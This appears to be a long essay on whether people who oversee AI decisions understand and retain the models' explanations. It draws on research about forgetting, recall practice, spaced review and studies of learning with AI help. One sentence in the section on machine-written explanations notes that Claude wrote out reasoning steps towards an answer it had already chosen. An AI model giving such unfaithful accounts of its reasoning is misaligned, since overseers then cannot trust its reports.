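Asking overseers to predict new cases avoids this problem, since each prediction is either right or wrong. For the loan rule, it is enough to test the four kinds of applicant with low income and high collateral. An overseer who has forgotten the conditions on sector and debt will get three of them wrong, and someone guessing at random has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. This check is easy because the rule is known and short. For a language model, somebody would first have to find cases that separate a good understanding from a partial one, and run the model on them.

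Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not show which ones had improved their predictions. But in experiments from 2020, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that results on predicting an AI's decisions did not carry over to tasks where people made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance on those tasks either. The bank would therefore also need to test whether its overseers catch planted errors.

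Giving people a chance to think first is not enough. Fernandes and colleagues hid the final answer behind a button in the full-trace group so that participants would form their own view before pressing it. That group had the largest overestimates, and its participants hardly mentioned the button in their comments. The researchers now suggest directly asking people for their own tentative solution while the model is still working, but they have not tested this yet.

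The timing of a check also affects its accuracy. In a 2003 experiment, Keith Thiede and colleagues had students read six texts, rate their understanding of each, and then take a test. Some students listed keywords for each text straight after reading it, some did so only after reading all six, and some listed none. Among those who waited, the correlation between ratings and test scores was about 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the other groups. Straight after reading, a student can still produce keywords from her memory of the wording, which she will forget first. After a delay, she has to rely on what she understood, so failing to produce keywords is better evidence that she didn't understand the text. An overseer who writes out the loan rule after lunch will probably learn more about her understanding than one who does it straight after reading the report.

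## Why does understanding fade, and what makes it last?

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person can do during or just after study, from learning, which is a lasting change that carries over to new situations. Immediate comprehension is a kind of performance, and durable understanding is a kind of learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. Some ways of studying improve one while harming the other.

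### Why a good session can leave little behind

People and animals can learn without performing any better. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that always found food there made fewer and fewer errors. Another group got no food until day 11, and until then they made as many errors as rats that were never fed in the maze. Once food appeared, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always been fed there, so they must have been learning the maze while they seemed to wander.

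The greater risk for an overseer is learning something quickly and then forgetting it. Practising one thing repeatedly in a single session usually brings quick improvement, but people usually remember more if they spread the same practice over time. In 1978, Baddeley and Longman studied how to train British postal staff to type new postcodes, and found that staff who spread out their practice learned the keystrokes more effectively.

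Bjork (2009) explains such results with a theory he developed with Elizabeth Bjork. A memory has a storage strength, which is how well established it is, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now. Performance depends on retrieval strength, so an overseer who read the loan rule five minutes ago can recite the debt limit, however weakly she has stored it. She may wrongly conclude that she has learned it well, since learners can be "fooled by their own performance" (Bjork, 1999).

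### The forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, made the first careful measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables, in rows of 13, until he could recite each row without error. After an interval he learned the same list again and measured the savings, the share of the original learning time he no longer needed. If a list took 25 minutes at first and 20 the next day, the savings were 20%.

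Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus’s experiment with Dros as the subject. Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and those of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
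|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

Ebbinghaus forgot more in the first hour than in the following month. The other three also forgot most at the start, and Dros's results differed clearly from the rest only at 31 days. He had learned all the lists for that interval early in the experiment, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises his 31-day figure to 13.7%, still the lowest of the four. Murre and Dros think the curve jumps slightly upwards after a day, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

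These percentages measure the time saved in relearning, but they are often mistaken for the share of material that a person remembers. Savings of 34% after a day mean that Ebbinghaus relearned the list in about two-thirds of the original time. When Murre and Dros counted the syllables Dros could say after reading a row once more, the number fell much more slowly than his savings did. The table therefore does not support the popular claim that people forget two-thirds of what they read within a day.

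### From syllables to prose

Ebbinghaus tried learning verses from Byron's *Don Juan*, but found that their meanings varied too much for precise measurement. He chose nonsense syllables because he could connect them with almost nothing he already knew. A reader can connect an explanation with what she already knows, so she should forget it more slowly.

No single curve describes how people forget meaningful material. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared how well five mathematical curves fitted 916 sets of results from 256 papers. A logarithmic curve, on which most of the loss comes early, was the best fit for the largest share of the results. A straight line was the best fit for nearly as many, and a substantial share showed no loss at all. On a straight line, people lose the same amount in each period, so they lose a growing proportion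 of what they still remember. Earlier work by Fisher and Radvansky linked straight-line forgetting to complex material that people had learned well, perhaps because they can rebuild a missing part from the parts they still have. If an overseer's memory of the loan rule follows a straight line, she may do well on a test the next day and still go on forgetting.

People also forget the details of a text faster than its gist. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022), participants listened to two very short stories and then retold them. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle downhill, the brakes fail and they hit a tree. The researchers counted the brakes failing as gist and the boy sitting on the handlebars as a detail, and participants could score up to 12 points for each kind. In the experiment that tested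 people only at the start and after a month, the average gist score fell from 9.9 to 5.6 and the average detail score from 7.0 to 1.6.

Participants' memory of the gist could also become wrong. They made two additions to the stories at the first retelling and 24 a month later, and all but one of these additions concerned a main event.

In the loan rule, the conditions on sector and debt look like details, but they decide some of the cases. Overseers may still remember them longer than readers remember the boy's seat on the handlebars, which has no effect on the rest of the story. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* describes a study of people who had read a novel years earlier, often at school, and remembered it fairly well. They were better at remembering events that had more causal connections. The loan rule gives no reason for its conditions. Adding that the bank ignores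 collateral in sectors where it would be hard to sell would give the overseer a causal connection, which might help her remember the condition.

### Recalling instead of rereading

*Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on how to remember prose for longer. They used two passages of about 250 words, one on the sun and one on sea otters, each divided into 30 ideas for scoring. In the first experiment, 120 students read one passage twice, for seven minutes each time. They read the other once for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, without seeing the text again or getting corrections.

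Five minutes after studying, students recalled 81% of the passage they had read twice and 75% of the one they had practised recalling once. Other students took the test later and remembered more of the passage they had practised recalling. After two days they recalled 68% of it and 54% of the reread passage, and after a week 56% and 42%.

In the second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage over four periods. They also predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember it in a week.

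| What students did | Times they read the passage | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Predicted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, then recalled once | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, then recalled three times | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

After a week, the ranking of the groups by how much they remembered was the reverse of what it had been after five minutes. Students who only read the passage, about 14 times, were the most confident but remembered the least after a week. The difference between one recall and three was small enough to be chance. Students who recalled three times also spent longer on the passage, because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period five. That extra time cannot explain the result of the first experiment, where the periods were equal.

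Roediger and Karpicke point out in *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018) that rereading had an advantage, because students who reread saw the whole text again, while students who tried to recall it revisited only the 70% or so that they could remember. Recall may help because it practises the skill that the later test requires, or because it creates more ways to retrieve the memory. Roediger and Karpicke's results fit both explanations.

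The benefit of testing lasts longer than a week. In Butler and Roediger's *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, testing soon after a series of lectures still helped on a final test a month later. Sacripante and colleagues found a similar benefit from retelling stories. After a month, people who had retold the stories after three days scored 8.1 for gist and 3.1 for detail, compared with 5.6 and 1.6 for people who had not.

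All these tests asked people to reproduce what they had read or heard. An overseer also has to apply a rule to new applicants, and Roediger and Karpicke did not test anything like that. Recalling the loan rule should help her keep its conditions in mind, but we can only infer that she would then use them correctly.

### When to come back to it

An overseer who plans to review an explanation has to decide how long to wait. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). People studied until they had answered every question correctly once. After a gap of 0 to 105 days, they answered all the questions twice more and saw the right answer each time. They took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that second session.

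| Time from second session to final test | Best gap between sessions | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 77% |

The best gap was longer when people had to remember the facts for longer, but it shrank as a share of that time, from 43% of a week to 8% of a year. The researchers estimated the best gaps from a smooth curve through their results, but the gains compare the best gap they tested with no gap.

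Cepeda and colleagues also fitted a formula that suggests why the best gap between sessions is longer when the test is further away. Recall *t* days after the second session is *A*(*bt* + 1)^(−*R*), where *A* is recall immediately after that session, *b* sets the time scale and *R* is the rate of forgetting. As the gap grows, *A* falls from 100% towards 76%, because people have forgotten more by the time they return. With the fitted values, *R* also falls until the gap is about a month, then slowly rises. When the test is a week away, slower forgetting has little time to make up for lower initial recall, so a short gap is best. When the test is a year away, slower forgetting matters more. Cepeda and colleagues present the formula as a reasonable fit, and other formulas also fit the data well.

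Waiting too long before a second session seems to hurt memory less than returning too soon. In a laboratory study by the same team, 150 people took a test six months after their second session. Those who had waited one month between sessions did best, those with shorter gaps did much worse, and those with longer gaps did slightly worse.

If the same figures applied to the loan rule, an overseer should review it about a week after first reading it to remember it for another month, or about four weeks after to remember it for another year. But the facts in the experiment were unrelated and had one-word answers, so the best gap for a rule with four connected conditions could be different.

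### Quantum Country

Andy Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen built recall practice into Quantum Country, a website whose main essay introduces quantum computing (Matuschak and Nielsen, 2019). The essay interrupts the reader with 112 short questions about what she has just read, and a few days later an email invites her to answer them again. Each time she gets a question right, the interval before it returns grows, from five days to two weeks to a month, and it reaches four months after five correct answers. If she gets a question wrong, its interval moves back one step.

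By the sixth round of reviews, the typical reader could still answer questions correctly after an average of 54 days without reviewing them. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, for an essay that takes about four hours to read.

The 54 days partly reflect the site's review schedule, because a reader cannot show that she remembers something for 54 days until she has gone that long without reviewing it. Matuschak and Nielsen wondered whether readers would have done as well if the first review had come after two months. Matuschak's later *Quantum Country data analyses* reports that such graphs exaggerate how quickly the benefit of practice grows.

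A better test is to withhold the reviews from some readers. In 2019 Matuschak and Nielsen delayed eight questions by two weeks for 25 readers, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Accuracy rose from 89% to 96% among 16 readers who reviewed the questions as usual. The groups were small, and the delayed group was still practising other questions on related ideas.

In a 2020 experiment, some Quantum Country readers went five days or a month without reviewing nine of the questions. Matuschak's *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third* reports that most readers who kept reviewing got all nine right, while most who went a month without reviews missed three or more, and about a third missed five or more. But his *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal* reports that readers did no better after five days without reviews than after a month,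 with medians of five and six right answers. He concludes that the experiment mainly measured the benefit of practice and did not detect any forgetting between five days and a month.

In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak says he has strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember what they read, moderate evidence that the reviews take little time, and only "emerging" evidence that readers would remember much less without them. He has no evidence that the method works for other subjects. He and Nielsen wrote in 2019 that they did not yet have a good model of what exactly readers were learning.

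The readers were also volunteers who wanted to learn about quantum computing, created an account and kept coming back. Six months after the launch, 195 of them had shown a month's retention on at least 80% of the questions, which Matuschak and Nielsen call an extraordinary commitment. Comparing groups of these readers can still show that reviews help people like them, but overseers whose employers assign the reviews may be less persistent. Matuschak also found that far fewer readers completed the reviews when the first interval was longer, so a gap that is good for memory may lead many people to stop reviewing.

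### Never understood, or understood and forgotten

If an overseer can't say a month later when collateral counts, she may have forgotten the condition or never taken it in. When working memory is overloaded, readers can lose one part of a rule while working on another, so they never learn the whole rule. Matuschak argues that people often fail to remember the details of a book because they never processed them.

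Roediger and Karpicke's figures can be used to roughly separate the ideas students missed at the start from those they forgot later. Students who read the passage in one period and then recalled it three times were missing 29% of its ideas after five minutes and 39% after a week, so about three-quarters of the week's loss was already there at the start. Students who only reread the passage were missing 17% after five minutes and 60% after a week, so most of their loss came later. These shares are approximate because different students took the two tests, and someone can understand an idea without managing to write it down.

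Quantum Country readers who went without reviews could not recall much of the material by the fifth day, but the 2020 experiment cannot show whether they had forgotten it or never learned it. Later data suggest that both happened. Matuschak's *Quantum Country users who forget in-essay exhibit sharp forgetting curves* reports that readers who missed an answer while reading the essay forgot quickly afterward. In *Quantum Country users seem to forget most prompts quite slowly*, he finds that forgetting was slow across all readers and questions, but he attributes this mostly to the many easy questions and notes plenty of forgetting among weaker readers.

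Relearning time could help tell the two failures apart, since someone who once understood a rule should relearn it faster than someone new to it. But Murre and Dros explain that this fails with easy material, because a person who can learn something in one attempt will also relearn it in one attempt, and will seem to have remembered it perfectly even if she had forgotten everything. The loan rule is a single sentence, so timing would probably reveal little. It would be more useful to have the overseer answer questions without the text just after reading and again a month later.

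Forgetting an explanation and never having understood it need different remedies. Recall practice can preserve an idea, but on its own it does not seem to supply a missing one. Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 21 of the 30 ideas on each of their three attempts. Without correction, recall practice can also preserve a mistake. If the bank tests an overseer only once, after a month, it cannot tell from a wrong answer whether she forgot the rule and needs a reminder, or never understood it and needs a rewritten explanation.

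## What do people retain from help and explanations given by an AI?

Most experiments on help from an AI test people once, within minutes of receiving it, so they can show what people took in but not how long they remembered it. They also tend to measure whether people can do a task without the AI, whereas an overseer needs to know how the model reaches its decisions.

### Recalling an explanation minutes later

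One small experiment tested people's memory for an AI's explanation of its own judgment. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025), 24 students answered ten questions about themselves, covering features such as gender, health and political orientation. A virtual robot used the answers to estimate how willing each student was to take risks, and suggested a choice in a lottery task. It then explained, for each feature, whether the student's answer had raised or lowered the estimate. One explanation was that a student with left-leaning views was probably less inclined to take risks. The students could then revise their lottery choice, and immediately afterwards they named as many of the features as they could remember.

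Students remembered few of the features in the explanations. When an explanation had produced no visible emotional reaction, they later named the feature about a quarter of the time. Some features were much easier to remember than others. According to the study's statistical model, a typical student had about a 54% chance of naming gender, 48% for current health and 43% for political orientation, but only about 5% for the model's baseline feature.

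Students did better when the researchers showed them each feature and asked which way it had pushed the estimate. The model implies they were right about 74% of the time on the baseline feature, when guessing would get 50%. People usually find it easier to answer a question about something in front of them than to think of it unprompted. This may be one reason an overseer who knows how debt affects a loan decision could still overlook a missing debt figure.

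These figures are rough, because the study had only 24 participants and was mainly about emotion. Fifteen students first spent five minutes recalling a frightening event, and nine recalled a happy one. A programming error also gave most of the students a wrong explanation for one feature, their attitude to the future. Later, 80% of the fear group but only 44% of the happy group gave answers that matched the wrong explanation. Some students may therefore have answered from their own beliefs or mood rather than from memory. For example, a student who already expected women to be more cautious than men could answer correctly about gender without remembering what the robot said.

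### Explanations that come with an answer

Overseers usually see an explanation together with the decision it explains. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn anything from seeing the two together. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned. The typical participant finished all 24 questions in about six minutes, so the last question on a fact came only minutes after the help.

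Each of Gajos and Mamykina's three experiments tested a different kind of AI help. The same people also answered some questions with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, and others with that feedback plus a short explanation. The researchers scored improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so a person who went from 50% correct to 75% scored 0.5.

| AI help | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, with right-or-wrong feedback only | Afterwards, with feedback and an explanation |
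|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

A recommendation with an explanation helped people answer the question in front of them, but they learned no more from it than from being told "right" or "wrong". An explanation without a recommendation helped at least as much at the time, and people learned from it. A repeat of the explanation-only experiment with new participants gave the same result.

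Gajos and Mamykina think people learned when they had to work out the answer from the explanation. Someone who reads that the second meal has more fat can just click on it, while someone who reads only that avocados are fatty has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion herself. The researchers did not measure this effort directly, but they cite a similar result for navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

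People did not learn more when they had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, which surprised the researchers. Earlier work had found that people who decide first are less likely to accept wrong advice. Requiring overseers to record their own view first could therefore help them catch some errors without teaching them anything about the model.

These results may not apply widely, because each participant saw only two or three facts with each kind of help, and the simulated AI was always right. Participants were also not experts and had nothing at stake. In the explanation-only condition, people who said they enjoyed hard thinking gained more than others (0.39 vs. 0.26).

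The content of an explanation also matters, even when it comes with a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, randomly assigned 628 people to five groups. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and fitness levels. They made five choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone.

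An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the one an untrained person would probably make, which the researchers predicted from other people's answers. For example, if the AI recommended pilates and most people would choose resistance training, the contrastive explanation was that resistance training builds muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility, which the person being advised also wanted.

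People who had seen contrastive explanations improved significantly more on the last five choices than people who had seen ordinary ones, though the two groups chose about equally well while the AI was helping. Contrasting the recommendation with a random alternative seemed to teach people less than contrasting it with their predicted choice, but the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people to choose first and then contrasting the recommendation with their actual choice taught them no more than using the predicted choice, and it left them feeling less competent.

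The whole study took place in one session, and Buçinca and colleagues say they studied only short-term effects. Their comparisons between kinds of explanation are more reliable than any comparison with the group that had no AI, because they removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI help.

For the loan rule, a contrastive explanation might read, "Refused, although collateral is high, because the business is not in a listed sector." That would correct an overseer who believes that high collateral always makes up for low income, but would do little for one with a different misconception.

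### Tests without the AI

Outside research on explanations, experiments usually give some people an AI for a task and then test everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this kind at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised alone, some with a standard chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

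KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. The test followed the practice it covered, so it measured what students had learned, not how much they would remember a month later.

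A study of professionals found no gain in knowledge either. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4. Later, without GPT-4, they answered a set of questions no better than a comparison group that had used the usual online sources. Unlike the comparison students in the school trial, who had to solve the problems themselves, the consultants without GPT-4 could look things up.

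Only one of these randomised experiments tested people again after a delay of several weeks. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, Akgun and Toker (2025) assigned students in an information systems department to use ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no tool. The 123 students who completed the study did three increasingly difficult tasks on data privacy. They answered factual questions, then advised an imaginary company, then evaluated a privacy notice. After each task they took a quiz without any tool. Three weeks after the last task they took another test, with reworded questions on the same material.

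| Group | Facts: quiz straight after | Facts: weeks later | Applying: quiz straight after | Applying: weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60.2 | 59.3 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Textbook | 66.0 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Google | 79.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| ChatGPT | 82.6 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 64.5 |

On the factual task, the ChatGPT group led the group without a tool by 22 points at first and by six points weeks later, when it was level with the textbook group. The students had no tool during the first quiz, so the ChatGPT group did know more at that point and then lost most of its advantage through forgetting. The school students with the standard chatbot, by contrast, seem to have learned less in the first place.

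The other two tasks did not show the same pattern. On the applying task, the changes over time were not significant, and the ChatGPT group kept most of its lead. On the hardest task, all four groups scored between 41 and 46 at first and between 40 and 44 later. Akgun and Toker note that the group without a tool did best on this task, but the differences were too small to mean much.

The study excluded 24 students who did not finish and five who broke the rules, leaving only 25 to 38 in each group. Because the questions had changed, a drop in a group's score may partly reflect harder wording, although that should have affected all four groups alike. The study is still good evidence that a quiz taken minutes after AI help can exaggerate how much people will know a few weeks later.

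### Programmers and the code they have just produced

Programmers who use AI have to answer for code they did not write, which makes them a closer match for overseers than students are. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the 52 mostly junior engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. The assistant could produce the correct code at any time. The engineers knew a quiz would follow, and took it a few minutes after finishing.

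Engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill needed to check AI-written code. The engineers who coded by hand ran into more errors, and the researchers think these engineers learned by fixing them.

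The researchers also watched recordings of the engineers and grouped them by how they used the assistant. Twelve engineers relied on it to write or repair the code, and their groups averaged under 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and their groups averaged 65% or more. Seven of these 12 asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. This resembles the nutrition experiments, where people learned from information they had to apply. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored better may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Some of the groups also had only two or three members.

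People understand code slightly less well when AI has helped them write it, even with the code in front of them. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues asked 69 students, researchers and professional developers to do one programming task with AI tools and another without, in random order. After each task, a language model wrote questions about that person's own code, such as where it performed an operation or why they had chosen an approach. The researchers removed trivial and meaningless questions.

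The median participant correctly answered all the questions about code written without AI and 87.5% of those about code written with it. After adjustment for differences such as the task and the amount of code, AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. The effect was largest for master's students writing a set of software tests, the task where AI had helped them most. They averaged 93% without AI and 55% with it.

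Participants answered the questions right after finishing the task, with up to 20 minutes and access to their code. The experiment therefore measured immediate comprehension, not how well developers remember code from 20 minutes earlier. Participants switched between the questions and the code more often after using AI, which suggests that they remembered less of the code. They had also finished much more of the task with AI, so they had more code to understand.

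*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that immediately after a programming session, 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. A quarter of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, and this rose to 41% in a later check. Among the students who had worked without AI, the share who could not recall any line stayed at 4% (one of 26).

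The result shows that people who use ChatGPT remember less of the text they submit, but it is only indirect evidence about their understanding. Recalling a line requires memory for wording, which readers of stories lose within the hour while they still remember what happened. A programmer can forget every line and still know how the program works. The students without AI had also typed more of the lines themselves and spent about 24 minutes on the tasks, compared with 16 for the students who used it.

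### Evidence without random assignment

Experiments like these are small and short, so some researchers have studied people's use of AI in ordinary life. They don't assign who uses AI, so it is harder to tell whether AI caused any difference they find.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform where students learn mathematics and take tests. The records did not show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems, with a total drop of 27% after eleven quarters. The drop was 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, and there was no detectable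 change for fifth-graders. The gap did not appear in supervised tests, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

The researchers then looked at students' knowledge, using about 6,700 answers from supervised college placement tests. The answers were to the few questions that the software assigns regardless of how the student is doing. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. For a student with a 60% chance of answering correctly, that would lower the chance to 53%. In unsupervised tests, these odds rose by 85%.

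Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains both changes. The rise in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students use AI during those tests, but weaker evidence of why supervised scores fell. If students' reading had weakened over the same years, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while AI use hid the decline in unsupervised tests. The timing of the fall and the experiments in schools make AI a likely cause, but these records don't prove it. The time between studying a topic and taking the test was also not fixed, so the analysis doesn't show how quickly students forget.

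In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani and colleagues followed 67 people through a month of regular AI help. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while the AI was helping. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

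This study comes closer to an overseer's routine than a six-minute quiz does, but Trattner points out that it had no comparison group. People who judged news for a month without AI might also have got worse, because they were bored or the later items were harder. Participants also kept using the AI during the month, so the result is about continued use, not what they would remember after a month without it.

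Gaps in understanding can show up weeks later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) draws on 621 diary entries by 207 students who built software in teams over eight weeks. Some students added AI-written code to their project without understanding it, and noticed only when they had to change it at a later stage. One wrote of having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language". Others used the AI to explain code, or rewrote its code before adding it. The study had no test of understanding and no comparison group, so the diaries show that both happened, but not how often, or how much AI contributed.

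Losses can go unnoticed for much longer. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which people's loss of accounting skill became apparent only when their organisation stopped using a system that had managed its fixed assets for years.

### From learning a task to learning a model

All these studies except the robot experiment tested what people learned about a subject or a task. This is partly because the research grew out of concern about students and workers losing skills, and partly because mathematics problems and quizzes on a programming library have right answers, so researchers can mark them. Researchers who study explanations of models have mostly wanted to know whether an explanation improves the decision it accompanies, which they can measure without a later test.

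People can learn a subject without learning how a model behaves, and vice versa. Avocados are fatty whether or not an AI mentions it, and a person can connect that fact with what else she knows about food. But the loan rule is true only of the bank's model. An overseer could become a better judge of loans by reading the model's explanations and still be unable to say when the model ignores collateral. She could also learn the rule perfectly and get worse at judging loans because she no longer practises. The experiments on programmers and students bear mainly on this second problem. They suggest that she may lose, or never gain, the knowledge of lending she needs to notice when the rule gives a bad result.

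The nutrition experiments are more relevant to remembering the rule, because they varied how people received an explanation while keeping its content the same. An overseer who reads "Loan refused: income is low and collateral is not high" gets the decision and the reason together, and can approve the report without working anything out. If she reads as the participants did, she may learn very little of the rule. But this is an inference from people who spent seconds on each question about food. Loan officers know their subject and are accountable for their decisions, and Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that experts making important decisions may engage more deeply than their participants did.

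Overseers also see the same rule many times, while participants in the nutrition experiments saw each fact explained only once. Repetition should help somewhat, but each report shows only the conditions that decided that case. An overseer may approve dozens of loans to people with high incomes before she sees one where the debt limit matters. Rereading a reason is also weaker practice than recalling it, as the experiments on rereading showed. After six months she might know the common reasons well but have forgotten the rare ones.

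## Do machine-written explanations teach as well as human ones?

The developer who built a model might explain its decisions to an overseer better than a language model could, but she is harder to reach. Experiments comparing human and machine-written explanations have mixed results. People gained little from long machine-written explanations, did well with short ones, and usually understood more when they could ask questions. Nearly all of these experiments tested people in the same session as the explanation.

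### How the two kinds of explanation differ

A language model can write an explanation in seconds for almost nothing, but people still take just as long to read it. If the bank's model decides 500 loans a day and each decision comes with a 300-word explanation, the overseer has 150,000 words to read a day, which would take about ten hours. Researchers have the same problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write many explanations of one problem-solving strategy. They used other models to score the explanations, and people checked only the top quarter.

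Machine-written explanations also read well whether or not they are right. A reader who can't check an argument may look for signs of a careless writer, such as muddled wording or emphasis on the wrong points. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but "AI has broken that signal". Mathematicians can have a computer check each step of a formal proof, but an overseer can't do that for a paragraph explaining a refused loan.

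Models can miss these errors too. One explanation that Ai and colleagues generated gave a method that works for gates in a single line but not for branching circuits. Three models scored it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10.

*Flawed but Memorable* (2026) describes a study by Lee and Song in which primary school teachers and their pupils struggled to tell AI explanations of programming concepts from human ones. The teachers preferred the AI's explanations of simple concepts and the human explanations of complex ones, such as repeating a step in a loop. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), 12 people with university teaching experience rated a language model's explanations of a student's progress above those of human teachers. These preferences don't show which explanations help students learn.

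A machine-written explanation may not describe what the model actually computed, as when Claude wrote out steps towards an answer it had already chosen. But human experts can't fully explain their own judgments either. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked people who had never taught maths to reply to children's mistakes. Some first studied a three-step guide based on interviews with expert tutors. Others studied guidance that a language model had worked out from the experts' replies to pupils. The second group wrote better replies, according to scores from GPT-4o. Experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies to check the scoring.

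The developer has an advantage over these tutors because she is explaining a model, not her own thinking. She can test her explanation by changing one fact in a loan application and running the model again. A language model can do the same only if somebody connects it to the loan model.

Finally, a language model can act like a tutor, rewriting an explanation for a newcomer or a credit officer and answering questions for as long as either of them wants. In *StudentBench* (2026), students spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor, between two tests in the style of the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. The second test had new questions that neither kind of tutor had seen, and students improved by equivalent amounts with human and AI tutors.

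### Long explanations of a short strategy

Ai and colleagues wanted to teach people how to find a fault efficiently. In a circuit with one broken gate, a person can connect a power source at some point and see whether the bulb lights up. If it does, the fault is before that point. The best test point splits the possible faults most evenly, because either result then rules out about half of them.

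A computer program learned this strategy from example circuits, and language models then turned the program into plain English. Other models scored these explanations higher than fixed templates from the team's earlier studies, although those templates had helped people learn.

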